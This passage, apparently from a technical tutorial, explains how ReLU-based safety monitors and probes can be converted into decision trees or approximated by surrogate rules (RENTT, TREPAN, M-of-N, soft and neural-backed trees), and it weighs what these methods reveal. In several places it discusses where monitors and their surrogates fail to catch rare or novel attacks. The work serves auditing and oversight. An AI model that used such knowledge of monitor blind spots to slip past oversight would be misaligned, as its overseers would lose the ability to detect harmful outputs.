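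Each path through the tree corresponds to one activation pattern, the list of which units are on and which are off. With $n$ hidden units, every path has $n$ tests, and the complete tree has $2^n$ leaves.

The test for a deeper unit depends on the path leading to it. Suppose the toy monitor had a second hidden layer containing the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both on, $h_1-h_2$ equals $2a-1$, so the test is whether $a$ is above 0.5. If only $h_1$ is on, the difference is $a+b-1$, which is always positive on that path. If $h_1$ is off, the difference cannot be positive. Three hidden units would allow eight leaves, but inputs can reach only five because the earlier tests determine the result of the new test on three of the four paths.

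In matrix form, the ReLU at layer $i$ becomes a diagonal matrix $A_i$ with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. With $L$ hidden layers, the logit is

$$z = w^{\top} A_L W_L \cdots A_2 W_2\, A_1 W_1\, x,$$

where the $W_i$ hold the network's weights, $w$ holds the weights of the last layer, and an extra input that always equals 1 takes care of the constants. Multiplying everything to the left of $x$ gives the weights at the leaf. In the original toy monitor, with both units on, that product is 6 · (1, 1) − 2 · (−1, 1) = (8, 4), which matches the top row of the table.

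The inputs that reach one leaf form an activation region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that every such region is convex, so if two inputs reach the same leaf, any input on the straight line between them does too. The paper also points out that neighbouring activation regions can share a linear function, for example when a whole layer is off. Such neighbours merge into one linear region, which need not be convex. A tree that tests the units one by one then contains tests that don't affect the output.

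Each leaf of the converted tree holds a formula for the logit, rather than the fixed answer of a standard decision tree. Adding an oblique split at each leaf that compares the logit with the threshold produces a yes-or-no verdict. The sigmoid requires no extra splits because it only converts the logit into a probability.

### From trees to networks and back

Early work went in the opposite direction, from tree to network. In Sethi's entropy nets (1990), one layer has a unit for each test in the tree, the next has a unit for each leaf, and the output layer joins the leaves that belong to the same class. The three-line version of the toy monitor has four tests and five leaves, so its entropy net would have a layer of four units followed by a layer of five. Because the tree determines the size of each layer and the output it should produce, a developer can train the layers separately. Brent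 (1991) worked on the same conversion and already called the idea "by no means new".

Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, explain that earlier researchers converted trees into networks because they had good methods for learning trees before back-propagation, the standard way of training networks, was practical. Lee and Jaakkola wanted to convert networks into trees, because good methods for training networks now exist, while oblique trees are hard to learn directly.

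*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* proves that every locally constant network, meaning one whose output depends only on which ReLU units are on, is equivalent to an oblique decision tree with fixed answers at its leaves, and vice versa. A network with $M$ units corresponds to a tree with $2^M$ leaves and $2^M-1$ tests, so 20 units are enough for about a million leaves. To convert a tree into a network, the paper's construction uses one hidden unit for each test.

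A few weights can define many tests only because the tests resemble one another. Lee and Jaakkola show that if two paths differ in a single answer, the weights of their next tests differ only by a multiple of the weights in the test where the answers differ. In the three-unit example, the test for the deeper unit has weights (2, 0) when both earlier units are on and (1, 1) when only $h_1$ is on. The difference is (1, −1), which is −1 times the weights (−1, 1) of $h_2$. The full tree therefore repeats the same few weighted sums in different combinations.

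The sharing seems to help with learning. Lee and Jaakkola tested single trees on 41,127 molecules, each described by 2,048 yes-or-no chemical features. They measured the chance that a tree scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Their trees reached 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best other oblique-tree method and 0.54 for a standard tree with one input per test. A random forest, which averages many trees, reached 0.80. Lee and Jaakkola limited their trees to 12 levels, but a tree of that depth can still have 4,096 leaves, and each test can involve all 2,048 features.

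The claim that networks are trees became widely known through *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022). In the abstract of the first version, Aytekin called the black-box view of neural networks obsolete. Two weeks later, the abstract of the third version replaced this with the weaker claim that the work "paves the way to tackle their black-box nature", which the mathematics supports.

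One of Aytekin's examples does produce a readable tree. For a small network trained to compute $y = x^2$, the full tree has 16 leaves, but only five remain after removing tests whose results are determined by earlier tests. The network has one input, so every test compares $x$ with a number. Each of the five leaves is therefore an interval over which the output is a straight line, so the function is easy to plot.

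### RENTT and the paths that data use

Building a complete tree is feasible only for the smallest networks, but most of its paths may never matter. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that builds only the paths that a given set of examples follows. At each layer, it records which units are on for every example, keeps the distinct patterns, and computes the weights of the next tests for those patterns alone.

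An earlier exact method by Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass is much slower than RENTT. Monke and colleagues fitted curves to the running times of both on three small data sets. Doubling the number of hidden units multiplied RENTT's time by less than three and the older method's by roughly 500,000. The small size of the data sets helps explain the difference, because it limits the size of RENTT's tree but not the older method's. One data set has only 150 examples, so RENTT's tree can't have more than 150 leaves, no matter how many units the network has.

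The trees grow quickly with more data and more units:

| Task | Hidden units | Leaves in a complete tree | Nodes in RENTT's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | 12 | 4,096 | 39 |
| Weighted sum of three numbers | 12 | 4,096 | 48 |
| Acceptability of a car, from six features | 12 | 4,096 | 398 |
| Type of forest, from 54 features | 96 | about 8 × 10²⁸ | 7,638,684 |

In all four cases, the tree's accuracy or error matched the network's. The forest dataset contains 581,012 examples, so its tree has about 13 nodes per example, even though it is a tiny part of the complete tree.

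The top two rows show a different problem. An absolute value needs only one test and a weighted sum needs none, but the exact trees have 39 and 48 nodes. This is partly because a single path has about a dozen nodes, one for each hidden unit. An exact conversion reproduces every unit of the network, including those the task didn't require.

RENTT's tree is exact for the examples used to build it, but other inputs may have no path through it. Suppose no message in the toy monitor's data had both $a+b>1$ and $b>a$. The tree would then have three leaves, and a message with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.95$ would belong on a branch that doesn't exist. Using the neighbouring leaf instead would give a logit of 6 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.95 − 8 = 0.7 and flag the message, while the network computes −0.2 and lets it through.

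Monke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest two ways to address it. The first is to add missing paths as new inputs arrive, which requires keeping the original network. The second is to remove only the paths that no input could reach, which takes much more time and memory. They describe building the trees from the training data in one passage and from the training and test data together in another. If they used the test data to build the trees, the match in accuracy between the trees and the network confirms that the conversion is algebraically correct, but it doesn't show how often a new input lacks a path.

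The missing paths are a serious gap for a safety monitor. An auditor most wants to understand new kinds of attack, and these are likely to produce patterns that the training data did not. A missing path could in principle serve as a warning, since it means the network is applying a linear function that no training example used. Monke and colleagues propose something similar, counting the examples at each leaf to find regions where the network needs more data. With a large network, though, even ordinary messages may each produce a pattern of their own, which would set off the warning almost every time.

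### What a leaf explains

Monke and colleagues describe their trees as "too complex to understand" and use them mainly to calculate how much each input feature contributes. Each contribution is the feature's value times its weight in the leaf that the input reaches. For the toy message with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, the subject contributes 5.4, the procedural detail contributes 3.6 and the constant is −8.

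This list is exact, unlike the estimates that LIME and SHAP produce by sampling, but the weights at a leaf are valid only for changes small enough to keep the input in that leaf's region. For example, the same message on a harmless subject, with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.6$, reaches another leaf and has a logit of −3.2. Subtracting the 5.4 from the original logit would incorrectly give 1 − 5.4 = −4.4.

Monke and colleagues call RENTT's contributions the ground truth and report that LIME and SHAP diverge from them by more than 150% on regression tasks and by up to about 10,000% on classification tasks. Some of that gap comes from a difference in definition, because SHAP measures contributions from the network's average output and RENTT measures them from the constant at the leaf. For the absolute value function, this made SHAP's contributions differ from RENTT's by a constant 0.5, though they had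 the same shape. Finding what a message would have scored with a typical subject requires a comparison across regions, which a single leaf does not provide.

### Counting the regions

The number of reachable leaves depends on the number of input variables as well as the number of units. With two input variables and one hidden layer, each unit's test divides the plane along a straight line. The first line makes two regions. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, each new line crosses all the earlier ones, so the $k$th line adds $k$ regions. A hundred lines make 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions.

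In general, $m$ units in one layer with $n$ inputs make

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}$$

regions, a standard result that Hanin and Rolnick quote. The table applies it to 100 units.

| Inputs | Regions with 100 units in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 10 | 19 trillion |
| 20 | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

If a layer has at least as many inputs as units, the units can be on or off in any combination. Probes with a hidden layer usually meet this condition, since they may take 4,096 activations as input. The six-layer probe that Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi trained on LLaMA has roughly 2,000 units in its first layer. If those are ReLU units with weights in general position, that layer alone allows about 2²⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Aytekin makes the same point about image networks, where 64 filters in the first layer are enough to produce at least 2⁶⁴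 branches.

Even the 20 named inputs that would keep a list of pairwise interactions short do not keep this tree short.

With several layers, the theoretical maximum number of regions is larger still, because the boundary of a deeper unit can bend wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier one. Trained networks have far fewer regions than this maximum. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, under mild conditions on the random starting weights, the average number of regions in a given volume is at most about $(T m)^n/n!$, where $m$ is the total number of units and $T$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $m$. How the units are divided into layers makes little difference. A large number of regions would require units to switch on and off many times as the input changes, which neither random weights nor ordinary training tends to produce.

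Hanin and Rolnick measured how the number of regions changes during training in networks with three layers of 32 units. For these 96 units and two inputs, the formula $m^n/n!$ predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the networks started close to this number. The researchers then trained the networks to memorise random labels for up to 5,000 random points, a task for which having many regions is useful. The count rose by only a small constant factor. In networks that classify handwritten digits, a straight line through the space of images crossed about 96 regions, or one per unit.

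These results rule out the most extreme estimates for a monitor with two or three inputs. They don't rule them out for a probe on thousands of activations, because Hanin and Rolnick counted regions only along lines and planes, and their bound returns to $2^m$ when the inputs outnumber the units. The digit experiment also shows that a leaf can cover only a small range of inputs. Gradually turning one message's activations into another's could change the applicable formula dozens of times.

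### Smooth activations and attention

The construction requires every unit to compute a function made of a finite number of linear pieces. ReLU has two. The maximum of several weighted sums also qualifies, because finding it only requires comparing them. The construction therefore covers the linear probe that outputs its highest moving average over a message. For a message of 1,000 tokens, the probe's output is given by one of 1,000 linear functions, depending on where the highest value occurs. Monke and colleagues extend the theory to convolutional and recurrent networks, but their software handles only fully connected ones.

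Most current language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and a smooth curve has no straight pieces. Aytekin claims in the abstract that the equivalence holds for any activation function, but a smooth one would require a tree with infinitely many branches, so a finite tree can only approximate the network. For example, tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and straight pieces 0.5 wide follow it to within about 0.024. Covering the range from −4 to 4 takes 16 pieces, plus a flat one at each end, so every test has 18 possible answers instead of two. Twelve tanh units then have 18¹², or about 10¹⁵, combinations, compared with 4,096 for twelve ReLU units. Finer pieces reduce the error but make the tree even larger. The weights of later layers can also magnify the error that remains at each unit.

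Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, causes more trouble. With two tokens that have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, attention computes

$$\sigma(s_1-s_2)\,v_1 + \big(1-\sigma(s_1-s_2)\big)\,v_2.$$

Attention multiplies a smooth function of the input by another function of the input, because its scores and values both depend on the input. Monke and colleagues assume that each unit applies its own piecewise linear function to a single number. The softmax in attention does not meet this assumption because it is smooth and takes all the scores at once.

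Replacing the softmax with a rule that picks the highest-scoring token would make a basic attention probe piecewise linear, because the probe's scores are weighted sums of activations. This change would not be enough for attention inside a language model, where each score is a product of two weighted sums, because comparing two such products is not an oblique split.

Linear probes and probes with ReLU layers can therefore be converted exactly into finite trees, but guard models and whole reward models generally cannot. A reward model's score head can also be converted, but the tree is a single leaf containing the same weighted sum as the head. All of these trees take activations as input and leave out the language model that computed them.

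### From "equivalent to a tree" to "interpretable"

The argument that conversion makes a network interpretable has three premises:

1. The network gives the same output as a decision tree for every input.
2. People can read decision trees.
3. The tree that comes out of the network is like the trees that people can read.

If all of these were true, people could read the network by reading its tree.

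The equivalence holds for ReLU networks, provided that the tree is complete. People can read decision trees, even ones with oblique splits and formulas at the leaves. *Programming by Rewards* (Natarajan, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2020) studied handwritten decision rules in commercial software and found that many had exactly this form, testing weighted sums and returning a weighted sum. One rule checks whether a table has fewer than 10, 20 or 50 entries and requires a different amount of data in each case. Its three tests use a named quantity, and a programmer chose each number for a reason.

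The argument fails because a tree converted from a network is usually nothing like that rule. The forest tree has more than seven million nodes, so nobody can read it all. A reader could in principle follow a single path, but a complete path has 96 tests, each on 54 inputs, so the reader would have to do more than 5,000 multiplications, repeating the network's arithmetic in a different order.

Proving that a network is equivalent to a decision tree shows that it contains nothing mysterious, but not that it is easy to understand, because two descriptions of the same function can differ enormously in readability. A much simpler conversion has the same limit. Any program that accepts a finite number of inputs is equivalent to a table that lists every input with its output, but this doesn't make all software easy to understand, because the table is too long to read.

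Even a small tree can be hard to interpret if its inputs have no known meaning. A linear probe on 4,096 activations, used with a threshold, is already a decision tree with a single test. This tree reproduces the probe exactly, but its test uses a weighted sum of 4,096 unnamed numbers. The toy monitor was readable because it had only two hidden units and someone had already decided what $a$ and $b$ stood for. A shorter tree that approximates the network can compensate for too many units, but the meaning of the inputs has to be determined separately.

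## Extracting shorter rules that approximate the network

The exact tree for the toy monitor simplified to three lines, which tested how dangerous a message's subject is ($a$) and how much procedural detail the message asks for ($b$). A one-line rule that flags the message when $a+b$ is above 4/3 closely approximates them. If all combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common, this rule agrees with the monitor on 35 of every 36 messages, or 97.2%.

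The disagreements all involve a middling subject and a lot of detail. For example, the single line flags a message with $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.95$, but the monitor doesn't, because it never flags a message whose subject rates 0.5 or lower. This threshold was the most useful finding from the exact tree, and the shorter rule omits it.

The one-line rule is a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates another. Some researchers still pursue exact equivalents, as in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025). But when the exact tree has millions of nodes, only an approximation can be short enough to read.

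### Reading the weights or querying the network

A survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2022) distinguishes "decompositional" methods, which use the weights to translate the network into rules unit by unit, from "pedagogical" methods, which use only the network's outputs on submitted inputs. Pedagogical methods therefore work on any classifier, including a guard model with attention or a monitor whose owner keeps the weights secret. Decompositional methods can show how a unit would respond to untested inputs, but they usually require a network with a particular structure.

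### M-of-N rules

An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extract such rules from the weights. They start with rules written by experts, turn them into a network with one unit per rule, and train the network on examples to correct the rules. Their method then translates the trained network back in six steps:

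1. Group the inputs to each unit that have similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete the groups that never decide whether the unit switches on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the sum at which each unit switches on.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with that sum.
6. Where possible, replace the weighted count with plain M-of-N rules.

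One of the paper's examples is a unit with seven yes-or-no inputs. After averaging, four have a weight of 1.1 and three have a weight of 6.1. Suppose the unit switches on when the total weight of its "yes" inputs exceeds 11. One large weight and all four small ones fall short at 10.5, while two large weights alone add up to 12.2. The four inputs with small weights therefore never affect the result, and the unit can be replaced by the rule "at least 2 of these 3", applied to the inputs with large weights.

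The M-of-N format saves a lot of space, since writing "at least 3 of 7" as separate rules takes 35 of them, one for each possible trio. An older approach lists combinations of inputs that are enough to switch a unit on. It produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for a network of about 3,000 links that recognises promoters, the stretches of DNA that start gene expression. The M-of-N version in the paper has nine rules, although some contain weighted counts and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

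The rules classified new DNA about as accurately as the network did. The paper also compares the rules' answers with the network's on training examples. For promoters, it reports 99% agreement, which must be slightly too high, because the rules matched only 98% of the network's correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. For a second task, finding the boundaries where cells cut out superfluous DNA, the rules agreed with the network 93% of the time overall and matched 31% of its wrong answers.

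Deleting small weights probably explains much of this. Towell and Shavlik argue that the extraction removes quirks the network picked up from individual training examples, so the rules can be more accurate than the network. This is an advantage for someone who wants good rules about DNA, but a defect for an auditor who wants to know why a monitor makes mistakes, because the rules no longer make most of those mistakes.

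The researchers also tried artificial problems with known rules. In one, an example is positive if exactly two of six conditions hold. They started the network from each of 15 damaged versions of this rule. With seven of them, the network could not learn even the training data. Whenever the extraction method learned the concept, it recovered the correct rule exactly.

The method requires units to be almost fully on or off and to keep roughly the meaning an expert gave them. A probe that starts from random weights and takes thousands of activations as input has no such meanings to preserve. Towell and Shavlik list as a limitation that the method depends on an initially comprehensible network.

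### TREPAN

TREPAN, an algorithm by Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, needs only the network's answers. It begins by asking the network to classify the training examples, and these answers replace the original labels. It then grows a tree from a single leaf:

1. Pick the leaf where a further test could improve agreement with the network the most.
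2. Collect at least 1,000 examples that reach this leaf, inventing new ones if the training data contain too few, and ask the network to classify them.
3. Find the test on one feature that best separates the network's answers.
4. Try to improve it by adding conditions, for example turning "2 of {a, b}" into "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}".
5. Split the leaf, and stop splitting any branch where the network almost always gives the same answer.

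Ordinary decision trees choose their lower tests using only the few training examples that reach them. TREPAN addresses this weakness by inventing as many extra examples as it needs at any depth and using the network to label them. However, it samples each feature separately, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. With strongly correlated inputs, such as a language model's activations, many of the invented examples would be combinations of values that no real message produces.

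Craven and Shavlik evaluated trees with at most 15 tests on four tasks with 13 to 64 named features. The table compares these trees with those from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the labelled data. Fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on test examples.

| Task | Network accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | TREPAN fidelity (%) | Tests in TREPAN's tree | Tests in C4.5's tree |
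|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The trees are short and more accurate than C4.5's, but their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network, should be compared with the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two classifiers that are both right most of the time will agree often even if neither imitates the other. For promoters, a tree with 87.6% accuracy and a network with 90.6% accuracy would agree about 80.5% of the time if their errors were independent. Their actual agreement is only a little higher, at 85.7%, so that tree describes the task more than it describes the network. The same calculation gives 72% for heart disease, far below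 the actual 94.1%.

Applying TREPAN to a monitor raises a practical problem because the network has to classify the examples that TREPAN generates. If the monitor takes text and the tree's features are properties such as "names a toxic chemical", someone has to write a message for every combination of properties that TREPAN tries. Li and colleagues add that the original algorithm handles only classification, so it would have to be extended to imitate a reward model's continuous scores.

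### Fidelity when flags are rare

Overall agreement gives a high score to a rule that never flags anything, and it can also rank the worse of two useful surrogates higher. The table shows three hypothetical surrogates for a monitor that flags 1,000 messages in a million.

| Surrogate | Monitor's flags reproduced | Extra flags | Overall fidelity | F1 against the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 99.90% | 0% |
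| Narrow rule | 500 | 0 | 99.95% | 67% |
| Broad rule | 900 | 600 | 99.93% | 72% |

The narrow rule has the highest fidelity because it makes only 500 mistakes, but it misses half of the messages that the monitor flags. Recall and precision show the difference when the monitor's verdicts are treated as correct. The narrow rule has a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%. The broad rule has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%, so the monitor would pass two in five of the messages it flags. F1 is more informative here than overall fidelity because it ignores the 998,000 or more messages that both the surrogate and the monitor pass.

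Testing on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged messages also exposes a surrogate that never flags anything, because its fidelity falls to 50%. But a balanced test can miss extra flags. The broad rule wrongly flags about 0.06% of unflagged messages, so a sample of 1,000 would probably include at most one such error, and the rule's precision would look almost perfect. An operator can avoid this by measuring recall on a large sample of messages the monitor flags, and precision on whatever the surrogate flags in ordinary traffic. Neither measurement needs human labels, because the monitor's verdicts serve as the labels.

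Rare events affect the search for a surrogate as well as its evaluation. TREPAN next splits the leaf with the highest score, which is the share of examples that reach the leaf multiplied by the share of those examples on which the tree disagrees with the network. A leaf that 40% of messages reach, with 5% disagreement, scores 0.02. A leaf that 0.1% of messages reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.0005, so TREPAN splits it later. If the tree reaches its size limit first, TREPAN may never split the leaf that contains the attacks. Training the surrogate on a set with many more flagged messages would change the order in which TREPAN splits the leaves.

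### Soft decision trees

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) use a network to train a decision tree that replaces it. Each test in the tree applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the inputs, which gives the probability of going right. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that is the same for every input. Because these calculations are smooth, an optimiser can adjust every test and leaf at once, whereas standard methods for training trees choose one test at a time.

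The training targets combine the true labels with the network's output probabilities, which is called distillation. If the network gives a badly written 3 a probability of 0.9 for "3" and 0.08 for "8", the targets include the image's resemblance to an 8, which the label alone omits. To classify an image, the tree uses only the leaf with the highest probability. Averaging over all leaves is slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have to cover every test in the tree.

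On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an eight-level tree reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% with the network's help. The network itself reached 99.21%, so the better tree made about four times as many errors. On a dataset of printed letters described by numerical attributes, distillation raised a tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, but the group of networks that supplied the targets reached 95.9%.

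A path through the digit tree has eight tests, each based on a weighted sum of all the pixels in the image. A reader can display these weights as a picture. In a smaller tree, one test near the bottom checks for ink in the two places that would turn a 3 into an 8. A tree trained on a probe's activations would have tests of the same form, but displaying the weights for its 4,096 activations as a picture would reveal nothing.

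The training method also assumes that each test should send about half of the examples each way, which doesn't suit monitors. Frosst and Hinton found that trees got stuck during training unless they added a penalty for uneven splits, which they weakened at lower levels, where an even split makes less sense. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, even the top test can't separate them from the rest and also send half of the messages each way. A developer would have to rebalance the training data or drop the penalty.

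### Neural-backed decision trees

Much of the accuracy gap disappears if the tree receives the network's features as input. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces the last layer of an image classifier with a tree. That layer has one list of weights per class, and the method builds the tree by grouping classes with similar lists. Dog and cat might be grouped first, then be grouped with horse at a higher node. Each node's weights are the average of the weights of the classes below it. A node assigns probabilities to its branches by comparing the image's features with each branch's weights.

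The classifier picks the class whose path has the highest total probability, so it can recover from an uncertain early decision. Suppose the top node gives "animal" 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45. If the animal branch splits evenly between "cat" and "dog", each gets 0.275. If "ship" gets 0.95 of the vehicle branch, its total is about 0.43, and the classifier picks it.

The table gives accuracy in percent for one network, ResNet18, on image collections with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

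| Last stage | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 94.97 | 75.92 | 64.13 |
| Ordinary decision tree on the same features | 93.97 | 64.45 | 52.09 |
| Neural-backed tree without the extra training | 94.38 | 61.93 | 45.51 |
| Neural-backed tree with the extra training | 94.82 | 77.09 | 64.23 |

The extra training rewards the whole network for getting the tree's intermediate decisions right. Without it, the tree loses 14 to 19 points of accuracy on the two harder collections. Because this training changes the network, the accurate tree doesn't explain the network developers had before. The extra training also helps when the network keeps its ordinary last layer, which then reaches 66.55% on TinyImageNet, 2.3 points more than the tree. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the best neural-backed tree came within 0.63 points of its original network.

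Wan and colleagues also tested whether the trees help people. Participants saw three images, one of which the classifier had misclassified, and used explanations of its predictions to identify that image. With the tree's intermediate decisions, 237 of 600 answers were correct, compared with 87 for heat maps of the important pixels. Guessing would give about 200, so the trees helped only slightly and the heat maps misled people. In another test, with very blurred images, 52% of answers agreed with the tree's prediction, although it was correct for only 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues interpret this as improved trust, but it would be a reason for concern in a safety monitor.

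The method changes nothing for a monitor with the two classes "harmful" and "harmless", because a tree with two leaves has a single decision, which is the original last layer. A monitor with dozens of harm categories could have a more informative tree, but the earlier layers would be just as hard to interpret.

### Rules for single neurons in OthelloGPT

Small decision trees can also describe parts of a network. OthelloGPT is a 25-million-parameter language model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. It predicts which moves are legal with over 99% accuracy, although nobody gave it the rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues fitted a separate tree to each neuron in the layers between OthelloGPT's attention steps (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025).

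The researchers trained these trees on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation from facts about the board. For each square, the inputs record whether it is empty, the player's or the opponent's, whether someone has just played there, and whether the last move flipped the piece on it. The trees have at most four levels, so each path combines up to four conditions. Joining the paths that lead to high activations gives a readable rule, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is mine".

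In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation ($R^2$ above 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They did better than sparse weighted sums and an older rule-learning algorithm. For trees that only predicted whether a neuron was on or off, Singh and colleagues reported F1 for the "on" class, so that always predicting "off" would not score well on neurons that are nearly always off.

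A tree can predict a neuron's activation even if the neuron doesn't affect the model's choice of moves, so the researchers also replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance dropped sharply.

The team also ran a more specific test of whether the rules identify each neuron's function. In Othello, a move to a square can be legal because of a line of pieces along a diagonal, row, or column. For each of the 60 playable squares, the team chose one such pattern, found the neurons whose rules matched it, and set their activations to zero. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with control positions where a different pattern did.

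| Effect on the legal move | Chosen pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit, all 60 squares | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average fall in logit, 48 outer squares | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

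The neurons mattered much more for the pattern in their rules than for the control. The strongest figures exclude 12 squares near the centre, which the team left out after seeing weak results there. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so other parts of the model must also contribute to it.

Much of the model remains unexplained. In layer 5 alone, 1,135 neurons fell below the cutoff, and the earlier layers, which compute the board state, had fewer neurons that fit simple rules. Singh and colleagues point out that four-level trees can't capture rules with five or more joint conditions, and that fitting one neuron at a time misses computations spread across several neurons or attention. The study also had a complete list of meaningful inputs, because the state of an Othello board is known at every move, but no such list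 exists for the traffic a monitor sees.

### Why short faithful explanations are hard to find

An auditor may only want a short reason for one verdict, such as the smallest set of signs that guarantees a flag whatever else the message contains. For a linear classifier, this is easy. Suppose a monitor computes

$$z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - x_4 - 2.5$$

from four yes-or-no signs and flags a message when $z$ is positive. A message has the first three signs but not the fourth. In the worst case, changing every sign lowers the logit to −3.5. Holding $x_1$ at 1 raises this worst case by 3, to −0.5, and holding $x_2$ at 1 raises it by another 2, to 1.5. The first two signs are therefore enough. Taking the signs in order of their effect always finds a smallest set.

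This shortcut fails in a network with hidden units, because the effect of one sign depends on the others. Trying every case quickly becomes impractical. If ten of 50 signs are fixed, the other 40 can still take about a trillion combinations.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) treats interpretability as a question about this kind of computational difficulty. A small construction shows why the computation can be hard. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2-x_3)$ outputs 1 if all three signs are absent and 0 otherwise, so it detects a violation of the condition "at least one of these signs is present". Replacing $x_2$ with $1-x_2$ makes the condition refer to the absence of that sign. If the network's logit is 0.5 minus the number of violated conditions, the network flags a message only if the message meets every condition.

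The shortest possible surrogate is "never flag", which is perfectly faithful to this network only if no combination of signs meets all the conditions. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even checking whether a one-line explanation is faithful can therefore be intractable.

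This is a worst case, and a particular monitor may be much easier to analyse. An auditor can also settle for a statistical check. If a surrogate and a monitor agree on all 3,000 messages in a random sample of traffic, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of that traffic. But if harmful messages make up less than 0.1% of the traffic, the surrogate could still disagree with the monitor on all of them.

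Access to the weights can make the search easier. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) notes that learning decision trees is NP-hard, then presents an algorithm that converts suitable networks into trees in polynomial time. The algorithm queries the network and also uses the network's internal structure, assuming that the activations linearly represent the intermediate steps of a tree. The result doesn't apply to a monitor that doesn't work like a tree internally.

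### Interpretable from the start

Cynthia Rudin's workshop paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. One argument for this is that if a surrogate sometimes disagrees with the network, some people will get the wrong reason for a decision, and if it never disagrees, the operator could use it as the monitor instead of the network. When the readable model makes the decisions, its explanation of them is correct by definition, though the decisions may still be wrong.

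The dilemma doesn't settle what to do when the readable model is less accurate. An operator may accept a monitor that nobody can explain if it catches attacks that a tree would miss. How often this trade-off arises depends on the inputs. On the DNA boundary task, C4.5's rules were statistically as accurate as Towell and Shavlik's network. On the heart-disease data, which also have named features, C4.5 was 13.5 points less accurate than Craven and Shavlik's network. That comparison doesn't show how a better method for learning readable models would have done.

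The gap is harder to avoid on raw images. The soft tree made four times as many errors as the network on handwritten digits, one of the easiest image tasks. Li and colleagues explain that ordinary trees need tabular data or hand-designed features and can no longer compete with deep networks. The same difficulty applies to text, where a single word rarely settles whether a message is dangerous. A useful test would be whether the message requests instructions for causing harm, and answering that usually takes a language model. Neural-backed trees keep their accuracy by leaving this work to a network, so the same dilemma applies to the layers below the tree.

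An operator who keeps the network as the monitor can still use an extracted rule to decide what to test. Suppose the rule flags every message that names a toxic chemical and asks for a quantity. An auditor can write a pharmacist's question that fits this description and submit it to the network. The network's output is direct evidence of how it handles such questions, even if the rule approximates the network poorly.

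## What a small classifier's inputs mean

An auditor can test a rule about toxic chemicals by writing messages that fit it. A linear probe is harder to test this way because its weights apply to a large network's activations, which nobody has named.

An auditor might want to know several things about a probe that flags requests for poisons:

- whether the activations contain enough information to separate harmful requests from harmless ones
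- whether the language model uses that information when it writes its answer
- whether the score rises because of the danger, the word "poison" or the phrasing of a request for instructions

A high detection rate shows only that the information is there.

### What a probe can find and what a model uses

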